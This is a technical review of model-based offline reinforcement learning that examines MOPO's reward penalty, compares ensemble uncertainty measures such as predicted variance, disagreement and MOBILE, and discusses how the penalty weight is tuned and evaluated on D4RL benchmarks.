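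The survey *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) concludes that a policy that maximises a very loose lower bound may do no better than chance. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that Yu and colleagues never specify a provably correct penalty. It estimates that, with a learned reward, such a penalty would have to be on the order of the largest possible value, which is 100 in the example.

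Penalties with provable guarantees exist for environments with a limited number of states and actions, where the learner can count how often each transition occurred. A neural network that predicts continuous states doesn't provide such counts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VI-LCB, a method that sets the penalty to the statistical margin of error on the expected next-state value. This is close to bounding G directly. One version of the penalty also uses the estimated variance of that value, so it can be small where all the likely next states are about equally good. With this version, VI-LCB needs about as little data as any method could in the worst case.

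Recent theory for neural models mostly keeps the form and main assumption of the 2020 result. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds the loss by twice the accumulated penalty, provided that the uncertainty measure is valid in the region the model treats as safe. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a paper on taking patients off heart pumps, relaxes this assumption. The scaled estimator may underestimate the true error by an average of ε per step, which adds γcε/(1−γ) to the possible gap between modelled and real return. With c = 100 and γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.001 adds 9.9.

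### The penalty in practice

The algorithm that Yu and colleagues tested replaces the theoretical penalty with a heuristic. As in MBPO, each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and the reward. The uncertainty estimate is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts:

u(s,a) = max over i of ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖_F

Here Σᵢ holds the standard deviations predicted by network i, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the heater's networks predicted only temperature, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.5 °C, u would be 1.5, and λ = 1 would lower the reward by 1.5. The networks also predict the reward, so its standard deviation counts towards u too.

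The rest follows MBPO closely. Yu and colleagues train seven networks and generate rollouts with the five that have the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. On the D4RL tasks, the rollouts last one or five steps. SAC then trains the policy on batches of 5% recorded and 95% imagined transitions. According to Lu and colleagues, the published code still uses all seven networks to compute the penalty, one of several details that differ from the paper or are missing from it.

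Yu and colleagues tune λ, using values from 0.5 to 5 in the D4RL experiments. They explain that λ should be larger if u underestimates the true error and smaller if u overestimates it. Their λ values are not directly comparable with 99, because u is now a standard deviation in the units of the model's outputs instead of a distance between probabilities.

With these changes, the proof no longer applies. The largest predicted spread may be smaller than the true error, so the penalised return may exceed the real one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator lacks theoretical guarantees. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy in the penalised model. SAC may not find it, and its value estimates can be too high for reasons unrelated to the model's predictions. Lu and colleagues describe "a breakdown between theory and practice" in this field.

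*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) offers another way to understand the practical formula. An opponent may replace the learned model with a worse one, but only within a limit on how far the two differ along the policy's path. Changing this limit into a penalty on the opponent for each unit of difference gives an objective closely related to the penalised reward. In this interpretation, λ is how pessimistic the learner chooses to be.

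Later work has kept the general form r − λu but usually replaced the original estimator of u. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this form as the generic penalised reward, but says that methods of this type usually calculate u from the disagreement between networks. Jackson and colleagues likewise use the standard deviation of the networks' predicted changes in state.

### The results in 2020

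Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO trained on the same fixed datasets, which amounts to MOPO without the penalty. They also compared it with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. The table shows D4RL scores, with standard deviations over six training runs where available.

| Dataset | MOPO | MBPO (no penalty) | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 35.4 ± 2.5 | 30.7 ± 3.9 | 2.1 |
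| Hopper random | 11.7 ± 0.4 | 4.5 ± 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Walker2d random | 13.6 ± 2.6 | 8.6 ± 8.1 | 9.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.3 ± 1.6 | 28.3 ± 22.7 | 36.1 |
| Hopper medium | 28.0 ± 12.4 | 4.9 ± 3.3 | 29.0 |
| Walker2d medium | 17.8 ± 19.3 | 12.7 ± 7.6 | 6.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 47.3 ± 12.6 | 38.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 67.5 ± 24.7 | 49.8 ± 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 39.0 ± 9.6 | 22.2 ± 12.7 | 11.3 |
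| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 63.3 ± 38.0 | 9.7 ± 9.5 | 35.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 23.7 ± 6.0 | 56.0 ± 34.5 | 111.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 44.6 ± 12.9 | 7.6 ± 3.7 | 6.4 |

The penalised method had the higher average on 11 of the 12 datasets, and its overall mean was 36.7 against 23.5. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the score rose from 9.7 to 63.3. The penalised method did worse only on Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 against 56.0.

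The Hopper result also shows that little of the theorem's guarantee held in practice. Behaviour cloning scored 111.9 on this dataset. The theorem compares the learned policy with every policy, including the clone, which should stay where the model is accurate because it copies the recorded behaviour. If the theorem's conditions had held and the clone's accumulated uncertainty had been small, MOPO could not have fallen so far behind. The poor score was partly due to the settings, since Lu and colleagues reproduced the poor result, scoring 24.9, and then reached 105.8 with twelve networks, rollouts of 43 steps and a λ of about 39.

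Yu and colleagues used two further tasks to test whether a policy could benefit from behaviour outside the data. In halfcheetah-jump, the data came from training a simulated body to run, and they then recalculated the rewards to favour jumping as well. In ant-angle, the data showed the four-legged Ant running straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. The results for both tasks are raw returns instead of D4RL scores.

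| Task | Best recorded episode | MOPO | MBPO (no penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | 1,808.6 | 4,016.6 ± 144 | 2,971.4 ± 1,262 |
| ant-angle | 2,311.9 | 2,530.9 ± 137 | 13.6 ± 66 |

MOPO did better than the best recorded episode on both tasks, so its penalty did not restrict the policy to the behavior in the data. On ant-angle, the method without a penalty learned almost nothing. However, MOPO's return fell as the angle increased. At 45 degrees, it earned 2,571, while the best recorded episode would have earned 3,169. At 60 degrees, it earned 841, about the average of the recorded episodes, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

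These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for MOPO retrained on the newer "v2" versions of the datasets. MOPO scored 90.8 on HalfCheetah medium-expert and 81.6 on Hopper medium-expert. It averaged 70.3 over the twelve datasets, compared with 61.6 for CQL, a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. The new scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2020, because the new Hopper data contain better episodes.

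On other benchmarks, MOPO has done much worse. Chen and colleagues report an average of 28.5 on NeoRL, another collection of locomotion datasets, where CQL averaged 56.1. Jackson and colleagues reimplemented MOPO and found that it did not beat behaviour cloning on any of their six datasets outside locomotion, which covered a robot hand, a kitchen and mazes. They attribute this partly to settings tuned for locomotion. The policy optimiser may matter too. When they kept MOPO's environment model but trained the policy with a method that also keeps it close to the recorded actions, this combination beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

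### Does the penalty measure the right thing?

NeurIPS reviewers of *MOPO* (2020) raised several of these problems before publication. One reviewer questioned the use of predicted variance because it reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which should be close to zero in the deterministic MuJoCo tasks, while the danger in offline learning comes from epistemic uncertainty. The reviewer concluded that either something outside the theory was helping or the benchmarks were a poor test. Another reviewer saw a "vast chasm" between the theory and the method. The meta-reviewer agreed that this gap was the most important limitation, but recommended acceptance for the strong experiments and the new theory.

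Yu and colleagues had some evidence in favour of their estimator. They compared it with a version that used the model's *true* prediction error as the penalty, which is possible only because the simulator can supply the correct next state. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the true error scored 6,984 and the ordinary penalty 6,406, but the method scored 6,409 with no penalty at all, so we can learn little from this dataset about the quality of the estimate. The penalty mattered much more on halfcheetah-jump, where the version without one averaged −981 and varied enormously between runs. On that task, the ordinary penalty worked as well as the true error, scoring 4,017 compared with 3,819.

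Chen and colleagues later tested directly whether the estimate responds to missing data. They picked 1,000 transitions from the Walker2d medium-replay dataset and found all the others with similar states and actions, about 50,000 in total. They removed these neighbors in steps of 10%, from none to all, retrained the networks each time, and computed MOPO's u at the original 1,000 points. The value hardly changed, although it should have risen as nearby data was removed. Computed with the same formula, u did rise steadily when they trained the networks with their own method, which also requires the model to agree with a value function learned directly from the data. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method and tested only one dataset, but the result supports the reviewer's suspicion that predicted variance can fail to reflect a lack of data.

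A third reviewer doubted that the approach would extend to images. A simulated robot's state is a short list of positions and speeds, and the ordinary distance between two such lists is a reasonable measure of how much two predictions differ. The reviewer wrote that it is unclear how to quantify disagreement when the model has to predict the next image, especially if the environment is random. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the left can change thousands of pixel values without changing the right action. In the *Doom* task, a missing fireball changes only a small part of the picture but can decide whether the player survives. The Wasserstein bound in the derivation is useful only if states that are close together have similar values, and pixel distance does not ensure that.

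## How can a model's error be estimated where there is no data?

MOPO's penalty uses each network's estimate of how much the next state varies. Chen and colleagues found that this estimate hardly changed when they removed the data around a point. Other measures use the disagreement between the networks. Lu and colleagues compared MOPO's measure with several of these, all computed from the output of the same ensemble.

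### Five measures of uncertainty

Suppose five networks predict the room temperature ten minutes ahead, each giving a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. At 40% power, which the old thermostat often used, the means are 18.1, 18.15, 18.2, 18.25 and 18.3 °C, and every σᵢ is 0.5. At full power, which it never used, the means are 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 °C. The network that predicts 24 °C gives a σ of 1.5, and the others give 0.5.

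MOPO uses the *largest predicted standard deviation*, max σᵢ. MOReL ignores the σᵢ and takes the *largest pairwise difference* between the means:

u = max over i and j of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

The *ensemble standard deviation* uses both the means and the σᵢ. It is the spread of the predictions when a network is picked at random for each one, and its square has two parts:

u² = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

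Here N is the number of networks and μ̄ is the average of their means. The first part, the average predicted variance, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of the means, represents epistemic uncertainty. At full power the two parts are 0.65 and 4, so u is the square root of 4.65, or 2.16.

| Measure | 40% power | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.50 | 1.50 |
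| Largest pairwise difference | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.50 | 2.16 |
| Epistemic part alone (as a standard deviation) | 0.07 | 2.00 |

At 40% power, nearly all of the ensemble standard deviation comes from random events, such as open windows. A penalty that includes this part discourages actions with random outcomes as well as actions with little data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses only the epistemic part, which comes from a lack of data. In a small test with two possible actions, one of them missing from the data, the epistemic part was about ten times larger for the missing action.

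The remaining two measures compare whole distributions. *Log-likelihood variance* comes from LOMPO, an adaptation of MOPO to images. It draws one next state s′ from one network, computes the log of the probability density that every network assigns to s′, and takes the variance of the results:

u = Var over i of log P̂ᵢ(s′|s,a)

*Leave-one-out divergence* picks a network at random and compares its prediction P̂ᵢ with P̂₋ᵢ, a single bell curve that summarises all the other networks:

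u = KL(P̂ᵢ ‖ P̂₋ᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average drop in log-probability when P̂₋ᵢ is used to predict samples from P̂ᵢ.

Both measures depend on a random choice. In the full-power example, log-likelihood variance is 43 if the sampled temperature is 21 °C and 632 if it is 24 °C. Leave-one-out divergence ranges from 1.1 to 3.2 depending on which network is left out.

### Checking the measures against a simulator

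Lu and colleagues tested all of these measures on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In their *transfer test*, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and ran it on datasets that other policies had collected with the same body. They then compared each measure with the squared error of the predicted next state.

Other policies' data may still look quite unlike the situations that a policy finds when it exploits a model. For their second test, a *replay test*, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They generated trajectories with these policies in the model, loaded every imagined state into the MuJoCo simulator, applied the same action, and recorded the correct next state. (Some imagined states might be impossible for a real body, but the simulator accepted almost all of them once extreme values had been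 cut off.)

The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the error. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks the transitions in exactly the order of their errors, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
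| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column, though its lead over the two simpler measures was small. On HalfCheetah, its correlation fell from 0.82 in the transfer test to 0.61 in the replay test. For normally distributed quantities, 0.82 would mean that the more uncertain of two random transitions also has the larger error about 81% of the time, and 0.61 would mean about 72%. So the measure was least reliable on the transitions the penalty is meant to catch. There was no such fall on Hopper.

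Log-likelihood variance was nearly useless for estimating model error on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues point out that likelihoods are notoriously sensitive and that the measure was designed for a different type of model, in LOMPO. Leave-one-out divergence was designed for online learning with far less data.

A penalty also has to be the right size, which rank correlation doesn't measure. For all the better measures, the linear correlation was lower than the rank correlation. For the ensemble standard deviation on HalfCheetah, it was 0.64 in the transfer test and 0.52 in the replay test. Measures that take a maximum can only grow as networks are added, so λ needs retuning when the ensemble changes.

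The replay test may also overstate how well the measure detects errors, because its policies were trained without a penalty. Training on r − λu steers policies towards errors that the measure misses, since it favours behaviour with an inflated reward and a small u.

An error estimate that correlates better with the true error does not guarantee a better policy. When Yu and colleagues replaced predicted variance with ensemble disagreement in MOPO, the results were about the same on D4RL and worse on the tasks that required behaviour outside the data. This may be because MuJoCo is deterministic, so a large predicted variance there usually means that the network has failed to fit the data, which makes predicted variance a sign of error too.

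### Error and distance from the data

The ensemble standard deviation identifies steps with large prediction errors better than it identifies steps far from the dataset. Lu and colleagues computed the distance from each imagined state and action to the nearest recorded pair, then tested how well each measure identified the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors and the 10% farthest from the data. When one step from the top 10% by prediction error was compared with one from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the top step 90% of the time. When steps were ranked by distance instead, the figure was 79%. The difference nearly disappears for the most extreme 1% of steps, where the figures were 93% for prediction error and 90% for distance.

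A transition's distance from the data does not always indicate how large the model's error is. In one Hopper trajectory generated by the model, some transitions closely resembled the data but were predicted wrongly, while others were far from the data and predicted well. Errors within a single rollout also tended to come in spikes, after which the model often returned to accurate predictions.

A penalty that follows prediction error lets the policy use unfamiliar actions that the model predicts well, such as 70% power for the heater. But a low u far from the data doesn't prove that the prediction is right. Lu and colleagues mention *feature collapse*, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. An unfamiliar state can then have nearly the same representation as a familiar one, and so get a low u even if the prediction is wrong.

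### Errors that all the networks share

The error of network i is b + eᵢ, where b is the error common to the whole ensemble and eᵢ is specific to that network. The difference between two networks' predictions is eᵢ − eⱼ, because b cancels, so their disagreement contains no information about b.

Suppose the heater has a safety switch that cuts the power whenever the setting goes above 80%. The old thermostat never went above 60%, so the dataset has no examples of the switch cutting the power. All five networks extend the same smooth trend and predict between 19.9 and 20.1 °C at full power, while the real room stays at 16 °C. The largest pairwise difference is 0.2 °C, the same as at 40% power, but the error is about 4 °C. Fifty networks would do no better, since they would be trained on the same data and would have the same tendency to extend smooth trends.

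In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) argue that epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of model error if the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment. Their method, Infoprop, treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same true distribution. It combines them, giving more weight to those with a smaller predicted variance, and uses the remaining disagreement to estimate how much information about the real environment is lost at each imagined step. Adding up these losses shows how far a whole rollout can be trusted, which a single-step measure cannot show.

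This method fails when all the models in the ensemble share the same error, like thermometers that all read two degrees high. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the ensemble is unbiased wherever its uncertainty is low, that is, that b is zero there. A one-wheeled robot trained this way raced much better than a conventional planning controller after 11 minutes of real interaction. But the robot kept collecting data, so it could discover a shared error by acting on it, which an offline learner cannot do because it collects no new data.

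Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured how much the models in an ensemble disagree when they all miss the same thing. They encoded camera images with DINOv2, a large vision network that they kept fixed, and trained three small predictors to forecast the next encoding. The task was Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block in a simulator. They also trained a separate network to read the block's position from an encoding, so they could compare the predictors' disagreement with the physical error in pixels.

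Disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well one step ahead under familiar conditions, with a correlation of 0.56. By the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. This decline matters for reward penalties because they apply to imagined rollouts.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through an episode. The predictors received the last three real frames, so their input included evidence of the change. When the floor became slippery and the block kept sliding, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual size. A change in the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual size, the largest increase from any of the changes.

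This happened because the predictors ignored the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, removing all signs of movement, the prediction error on the slippery floor hardly changed. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Networks with different starting weights or encoders might extrapolate in more varied ways, but Khan and Šiljak do not expect this to help if all the networks ignore the block's motion.

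The experiment covers one task and three predictors, which had about 5% of the original model's training. A slippery floor is also a change in the environment, whereas offline learning usually assumes the environment stays the same. However, the insensitivity to motion also appeared in the fully trained original model.

*Biased Dreams* (2026) describes another way for disagreement to shrink as errors grow. It studies recurrent state-space models, which compress observations into an internal state and predict how that state changes. Long rollouts in these models drifted towards internal states that the model had learned well. The networks' predictions differed little in those states, even though the rollout had moved away from the real outcome. In tasks with frequent rewards, these states also tended to have high rewards, which may make predicted returns too high. Khan and Šiljak looked for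 the same drift and did not find it. In their model, disagreement kept growing over 50 steps but became worse at ranking the errors.

### Counting only errors that affect value

A measure of disagreement about states gives a one-degree disagreement about temperature the same weight whether or not it affects later rewards. The error G, used to derive the penalty, counts only what affects the return, but computing it requires the real value function.

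Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) return to a quantity close to G in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that MOPO-style measures are only loose bounds on the ideal penalty, which is the error in the bootstrapped target r + γQ(s′,a′). Their method, MOBILE, uses the learner's current value function to estimate this error for each imagined state and action.

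1. Use the ensemble to generate several possible next states.
2. Let the policy choose an action in each one, and look up the estimated value Q(s′,a′).
3. Compute the target r + γQ(s′,a′) for each next state.
4. Take the spread of these targets as u.
5. Subtract λu from the target used to update the value function.

Suppose the five networks again predict 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 °C at full power, and the estimated values of these temperatures are −18, −12, −10, −12 and −22. With a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, the targets are −17.2, −11.8, −10, −11.8 and −20.8. Their standard deviation is 4.0. If the update uses the prediction of 20 °C and λ is 1, the target falls from −11.8 to −15.8. If every temperature had the same value, u would be zero and there would be no penalty. (Published descriptions of MOBILE differ on whether the spread is a standard deviation or a variance, which changes the meaning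 of λ.)

Sun and colleagues report that this estimate was significantly closer to the true error in the target than the estimates from the methods they compared it with, and that MOBILE beat earlier methods on most D4RL and NeoRL tasks. The theory for this type of penalty is also simpler. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem that if the penalty is always at least as large as the error in the target, then with high probability the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

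MOBILE's weak point is the value function. If the value function wrongly assigns the same value to 16 °C and 20 °C, MOBILE applies no penalty. MOBILE also misses any error that the whole ensemble shares. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that penalties based on model uncertainty, including MOBILE's, disappear when the model is perfect, even if the estimated values are far too high.

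Sampling adds noise. MOBILE uses ten samples, and for normally distributed targets, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by about a quarter. Akgül and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. Their method, MOMBO, takes the mean and variance of the predicted next state and computes how each layer of the value network changes them. Many layers apply the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the output is

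μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An input with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats this output as normally distributed again and passes it to the next layer. This costs about as much as two samples. It is an approximation, because it ignores correlations between the units of a layer. In Akgül and colleagues' experiments, MOMBO learned faster than the sampling methods and ended at about the same level of performance.

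*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses the ensemble's value estimates without computing a penalty. It distinguishes uncertainty from gaps in the data from uncertainty about which of several models is right. Its method, PhyB, calculates the expected next-state value qᵢ under each of N models, keeps the k models with the lowest values, and averages those with weights proportional to exp(−qᵢ/β). As β increases, the weights go from being almost entirely on the model with the lowest value to being almost equal across the k models.

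In the heater example, keeping the two lowest values, −22 and −18, with β = 4 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Their weighted average is −20.9, so the target is −19.8. The plain average of the five targets is −14.3, and the lowest is −20.8. PhyB's caution can thus range from using the worst model to averaging several of the worst. Lin and colleagues prove that this caution increases with N and decreases with k.

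They report state-of-the-art results on D4RL with one fixed group of settings. Their proof that PhyB does not overestimate the real return assumes that the ensemble includes the true dynamics, an assumption that would fail for the heater with the safety switch. Even if the assumption holds, the proof allows the estimate to exceed the real return by up to βγ log k/(1−γ), which is 25 in this example.

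### Estimates for models too large to ensemble

Training five copies of a small network takes little compute, but training five copies of a large video model may take too much. Khan and Šiljak tested a compromise in which the copies share one large encoder and only the small predictor is trained several times. Any information the encoder leaves out is then missing from every copy.

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) needs only one model and one value function v̂. It estimates the value of a state several times, each time running the model for a different number of steps k before using v̂:

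v̂ₖ(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv̂(sₖ)

If the model and the value function are both correct, all these estimates are equal. Suppose v̂ gives the current room a value of −12. One imagined step with a reward of −1 leads to a state worth −13, so the one-step estimate is −12.7. A second step with the same reward leads to a state worth −25, so the two-step estimate is −22.2. The standard deviation of the three estimates is 4.6, a sign that the model or the value function is wrong. In offline learning, the estimates can agree even where the model is wrong, because a value function trained on the model's own rollouts learns to be consistent with them.

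Another option is to measure how unusual an input is, for instance by its distance from the training data in the encoder's representation. This needs no extra networks, but Khan and Šiljak note that such a score depends on appearance, and a slippery floor can look like any other. They had more success with the *residual*, the difference between the predicted and observed frames, which rose to 2.08 times its usual size on the slippery floor. A robot could use the residual during operation to decide when to slow down or ask for help, but it can be computed only after a real step, so it cannot be used to penalize imagined steps.

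## How large should the penalty be?

In the earlier example, the familiar action is worth 1.2 and the ten unfamiliar ones are worth 1.0 each. The model predicts the familiar action exactly, so its u is 0. The errors on the unfamiliar actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, so u is 0.5 for each of them if the learner has estimated this correctly. An unfamiliar action then outscores the familiar one only if the model overestimates it by more than 0.2 + 0.5λ. Without a penalty, at least one of the ten nearly always outscores it. With λ = 2, the error has to exceed 1.2, which is rare.

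The penalty also applies to actions worth taking. Suppose an eleventh unfamiliar action has a true reward of 2.0. The learner has no data to distinguish it from the other ten, so the action has the same u and gets the same deduction.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of the ten poor actions outscores the familiar one | 98.5% | 57% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Chance that the good action outscores the familiar one | 95% | 73% | 34% | 8% |
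| Average true reward of the chosen action, if there is no good action | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Average true reward of the chosen action, if there is one | 1.66 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 1.26 |

The best λ depends on whether the good action exists, which is unknown to the learner. A small penalty helps here if there is no good action and does little harm if there is one. Raising λ from 0 to 1 improves the result by 0.08 in the first case and worsens it by 0.02 in the second. Raising it from 2 to 3 improves the result by less than 0.02 in the first case and worsens it by 0.19 in the second.

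### Why λ cannot be set alone

These figures assume that u matches the true size of the errors. If the estimator gave 0.25 instead of 0.5, λ = 2 would produce the results in the λ = 1 column, with a 57% chance of a wrong choice instead of 8%. Real estimators differ by more than this. For the heater at full power, the largest pairwise difference between the networks was 6.0 and the largest predicted standard deviation was 1.5, so the same λ would deduct four times as much with the first measure as with the second. The theoretical λ of 99 doesn't apply to these measures either.

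No choice of λ makes a variance penalty match a standard deviation penalty everywhere, because squaring changes small and large values by different factors. A standard deviation of 0.1 becomes a variance of 0.01, while one of 2 becomes 4. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble variance never performed well in their Hopper experiments, although the standard deviation did. On HalfCheetah, the variance brought large gains.

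The penalty's scale also depends on the number of networks. If the networks' predictions are normally distributed, the largest difference between any two of them averages 2.3 standard deviations with five networks and 3.1 with ten, so going from five to ten raises a penalty based on this difference by about a third. The ensemble standard deviation hardly changes, so a penalty based on it is easier to tune.

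Longer rollouts give the policy more chances to reach a state that the model predicts badly, and one greatly inflated reward can outweigh many small penalties. Lu and colleagues found that the median prediction error across 30,000 imagined trajectories rose with the step number on almost every dataset. A λ large enough for five-step rollouts may therefore be too small for forty-step ones. Shortening rollouts, however, leaves less data on what the current policy does.

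### The tuning experiments of 2021

For each of the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, Lu and colleagues searched jointly over the uncertainty measure, λ, the rollout length (1 to 50 steps) and the number of networks used for the penalty (1 to 15). They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones. The last two columns of the table compare the resulting scores with those of MOPO in the same code with its usual settings.

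| Dataset | Measure | Networks | λ | Steps | Tuned score | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | ensemble std. dev. | 10 | 6.64 | 12 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | ensemble variance | 12 | 5.92 | 6 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | ensemble variance | 11 | 0.96 | 37 | 58.0 | 52.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | largest predicted std. dev. | 7 | 4.56 | 5 | 104.2 | 67.6 |
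| Hopper random | ensemble std. dev. | 6 | 4.46 | 47 | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| Hopper medium | ensemble std. dev. | 7 | 37.28 | 42 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | largest predicted std. dev. | 7 | 5.90 | 5 | 90.8 | 66.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | largest predicted std. dev. | 12 | 39.08 | 43 | 105.8 | 24.9 |
| Walker2d random | ensemble variance | 10 | 0.21 | 12 | 21.7 | 13.6 |
| Walker2d medium | ensemble std. dev. | 8 | 5.28 | 14 | 79.7 | −0.1 |
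| Walker2d medium-replay | ensemble std. dev. | 13 | 2.48 | 47 | 65.8 | 37.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | ensemble std. dev. | 12 | 0.99 | 37 | 97.1 | 46.2 |

The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, and the gain was statistically significant on nine datasets. Most methods at the time used rollouts of about five steps, and Lu and colleagues concluded that much longer rollouts with larger penalties usually work better. The table supports longer rollouts more clearly than larger penalties. Nine of the twelve best settings used at least 12 steps, but the best λ followed no simple rule. Even among the six datasets where the search selected the ensemble standard deviation, λ ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. Some of that spread may be noise, since the search used only one training run per setting.

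Tuning separately for each dataset took about 200 hours on one graphics card, so they also tried one setting for all datasets, with ten networks, the ensemble standard deviation and 20-step rollouts. They set a target for the average deduction λu and let the program adjust λ during training to meet it. With a target of 1 and an average u of 0.2, for example, λ would settle near 5. This shared setting averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO, even though MOPO's settings came from a grid search on each dataset.

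A fixed target removes the problem of units, but if u doubles because the model really is twice as bad, the rule halves λ and cancels the extra caution. Lu and colleagues also reported an average of 57.8 when they took the better of two shared settings on each dataset, but someone with only offline data would not know which was better.

Tuning helped more on some tasks than on others. In the simulated robot hand tasks, rewards are rare and some of the data come from human demonstrations. On one of these tasks, handling a pen, tuning raised the score with expert data from 15.1 to 50.6, still below the 107.0 that the model-free method CQL scored on the same data.

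### Tuning without the real environment

Lu and colleagues hoped future methods would assess policies "without querying the environment", which implies theirs did query it. Querying a simulator takes only computing time, but in the situations offline learning is meant for, such as medicine, testing a bad λ means running a bad policy in the real world.

The learned model cannot simply replace those trials. The highest penalised return can only fall as λ grows, because every deduction gets larger, so choosing λ to maximise it always gives λ = 0. The model's unpenalised return has the same defect. A larger λ makes the policy give up some predicted reward to avoid uncertainty, so the least cautious policy looks best in the model regardless of how it performs in the real environment.

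Many published results nevertheless depend on evaluations in the real environment that the papers do not count. Jackson and colleagues distinguish between training one policy offline and deploying it untested, and training many policies offline and choosing among them by running them in the real environment. They argue that many papers present the second procedure as the first. Because the amount of tuning differs between papers, the published scores depend on the tuning budget as well as the algorithm.

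Their alternative makes the budget explicit. It defines a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, which is required to be the same on every dataset. The evaluation has four steps.

1. Draw settings at random from the range, train a policy with each (20 in their experiments), and record each policy's scores over many real episodes.
2. Pick eight of these policies at random and simulate a tuning process that can test one policy for one episode at a time. A standard rule decides which to test next, favouring policies that have scored well or have had few tests.
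3. After each test, note which policy the process would deploy and look up that policy's true average score.
4. Repeat this 500 times and average the results, which gives a curve of performance against the number of real episodes used.

Jackson and colleagues ran ten algorithms through this procedure on nine datasets. Three were model-based: MOPO, MOReL, and COMBO, which lowers the estimated values of imagined behaviour instead of penalising its rewards. Outside locomotion, none of the three beat behaviour cloning. None ranked above sixth there at any budget of test episodes.

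The procedure also showed that testing policies on too few episodes can lead to choosing a worse one. On the Hopper medium dataset, a model-free method produced a group of policies that were mediocre on average but occasionally scored higher than the consistently good ones. Suppose a good policy always scores 90, and each erratic policy averages 70 but scores 100 in 30% of its episodes. After one episode each, the chance that an erratic policy looks best is 30% with one erratic policy and 76% with four. Testing more erratic policies once each therefore makes a bad choice more likely, until there are enough repeated tests to estimate each policy's average.

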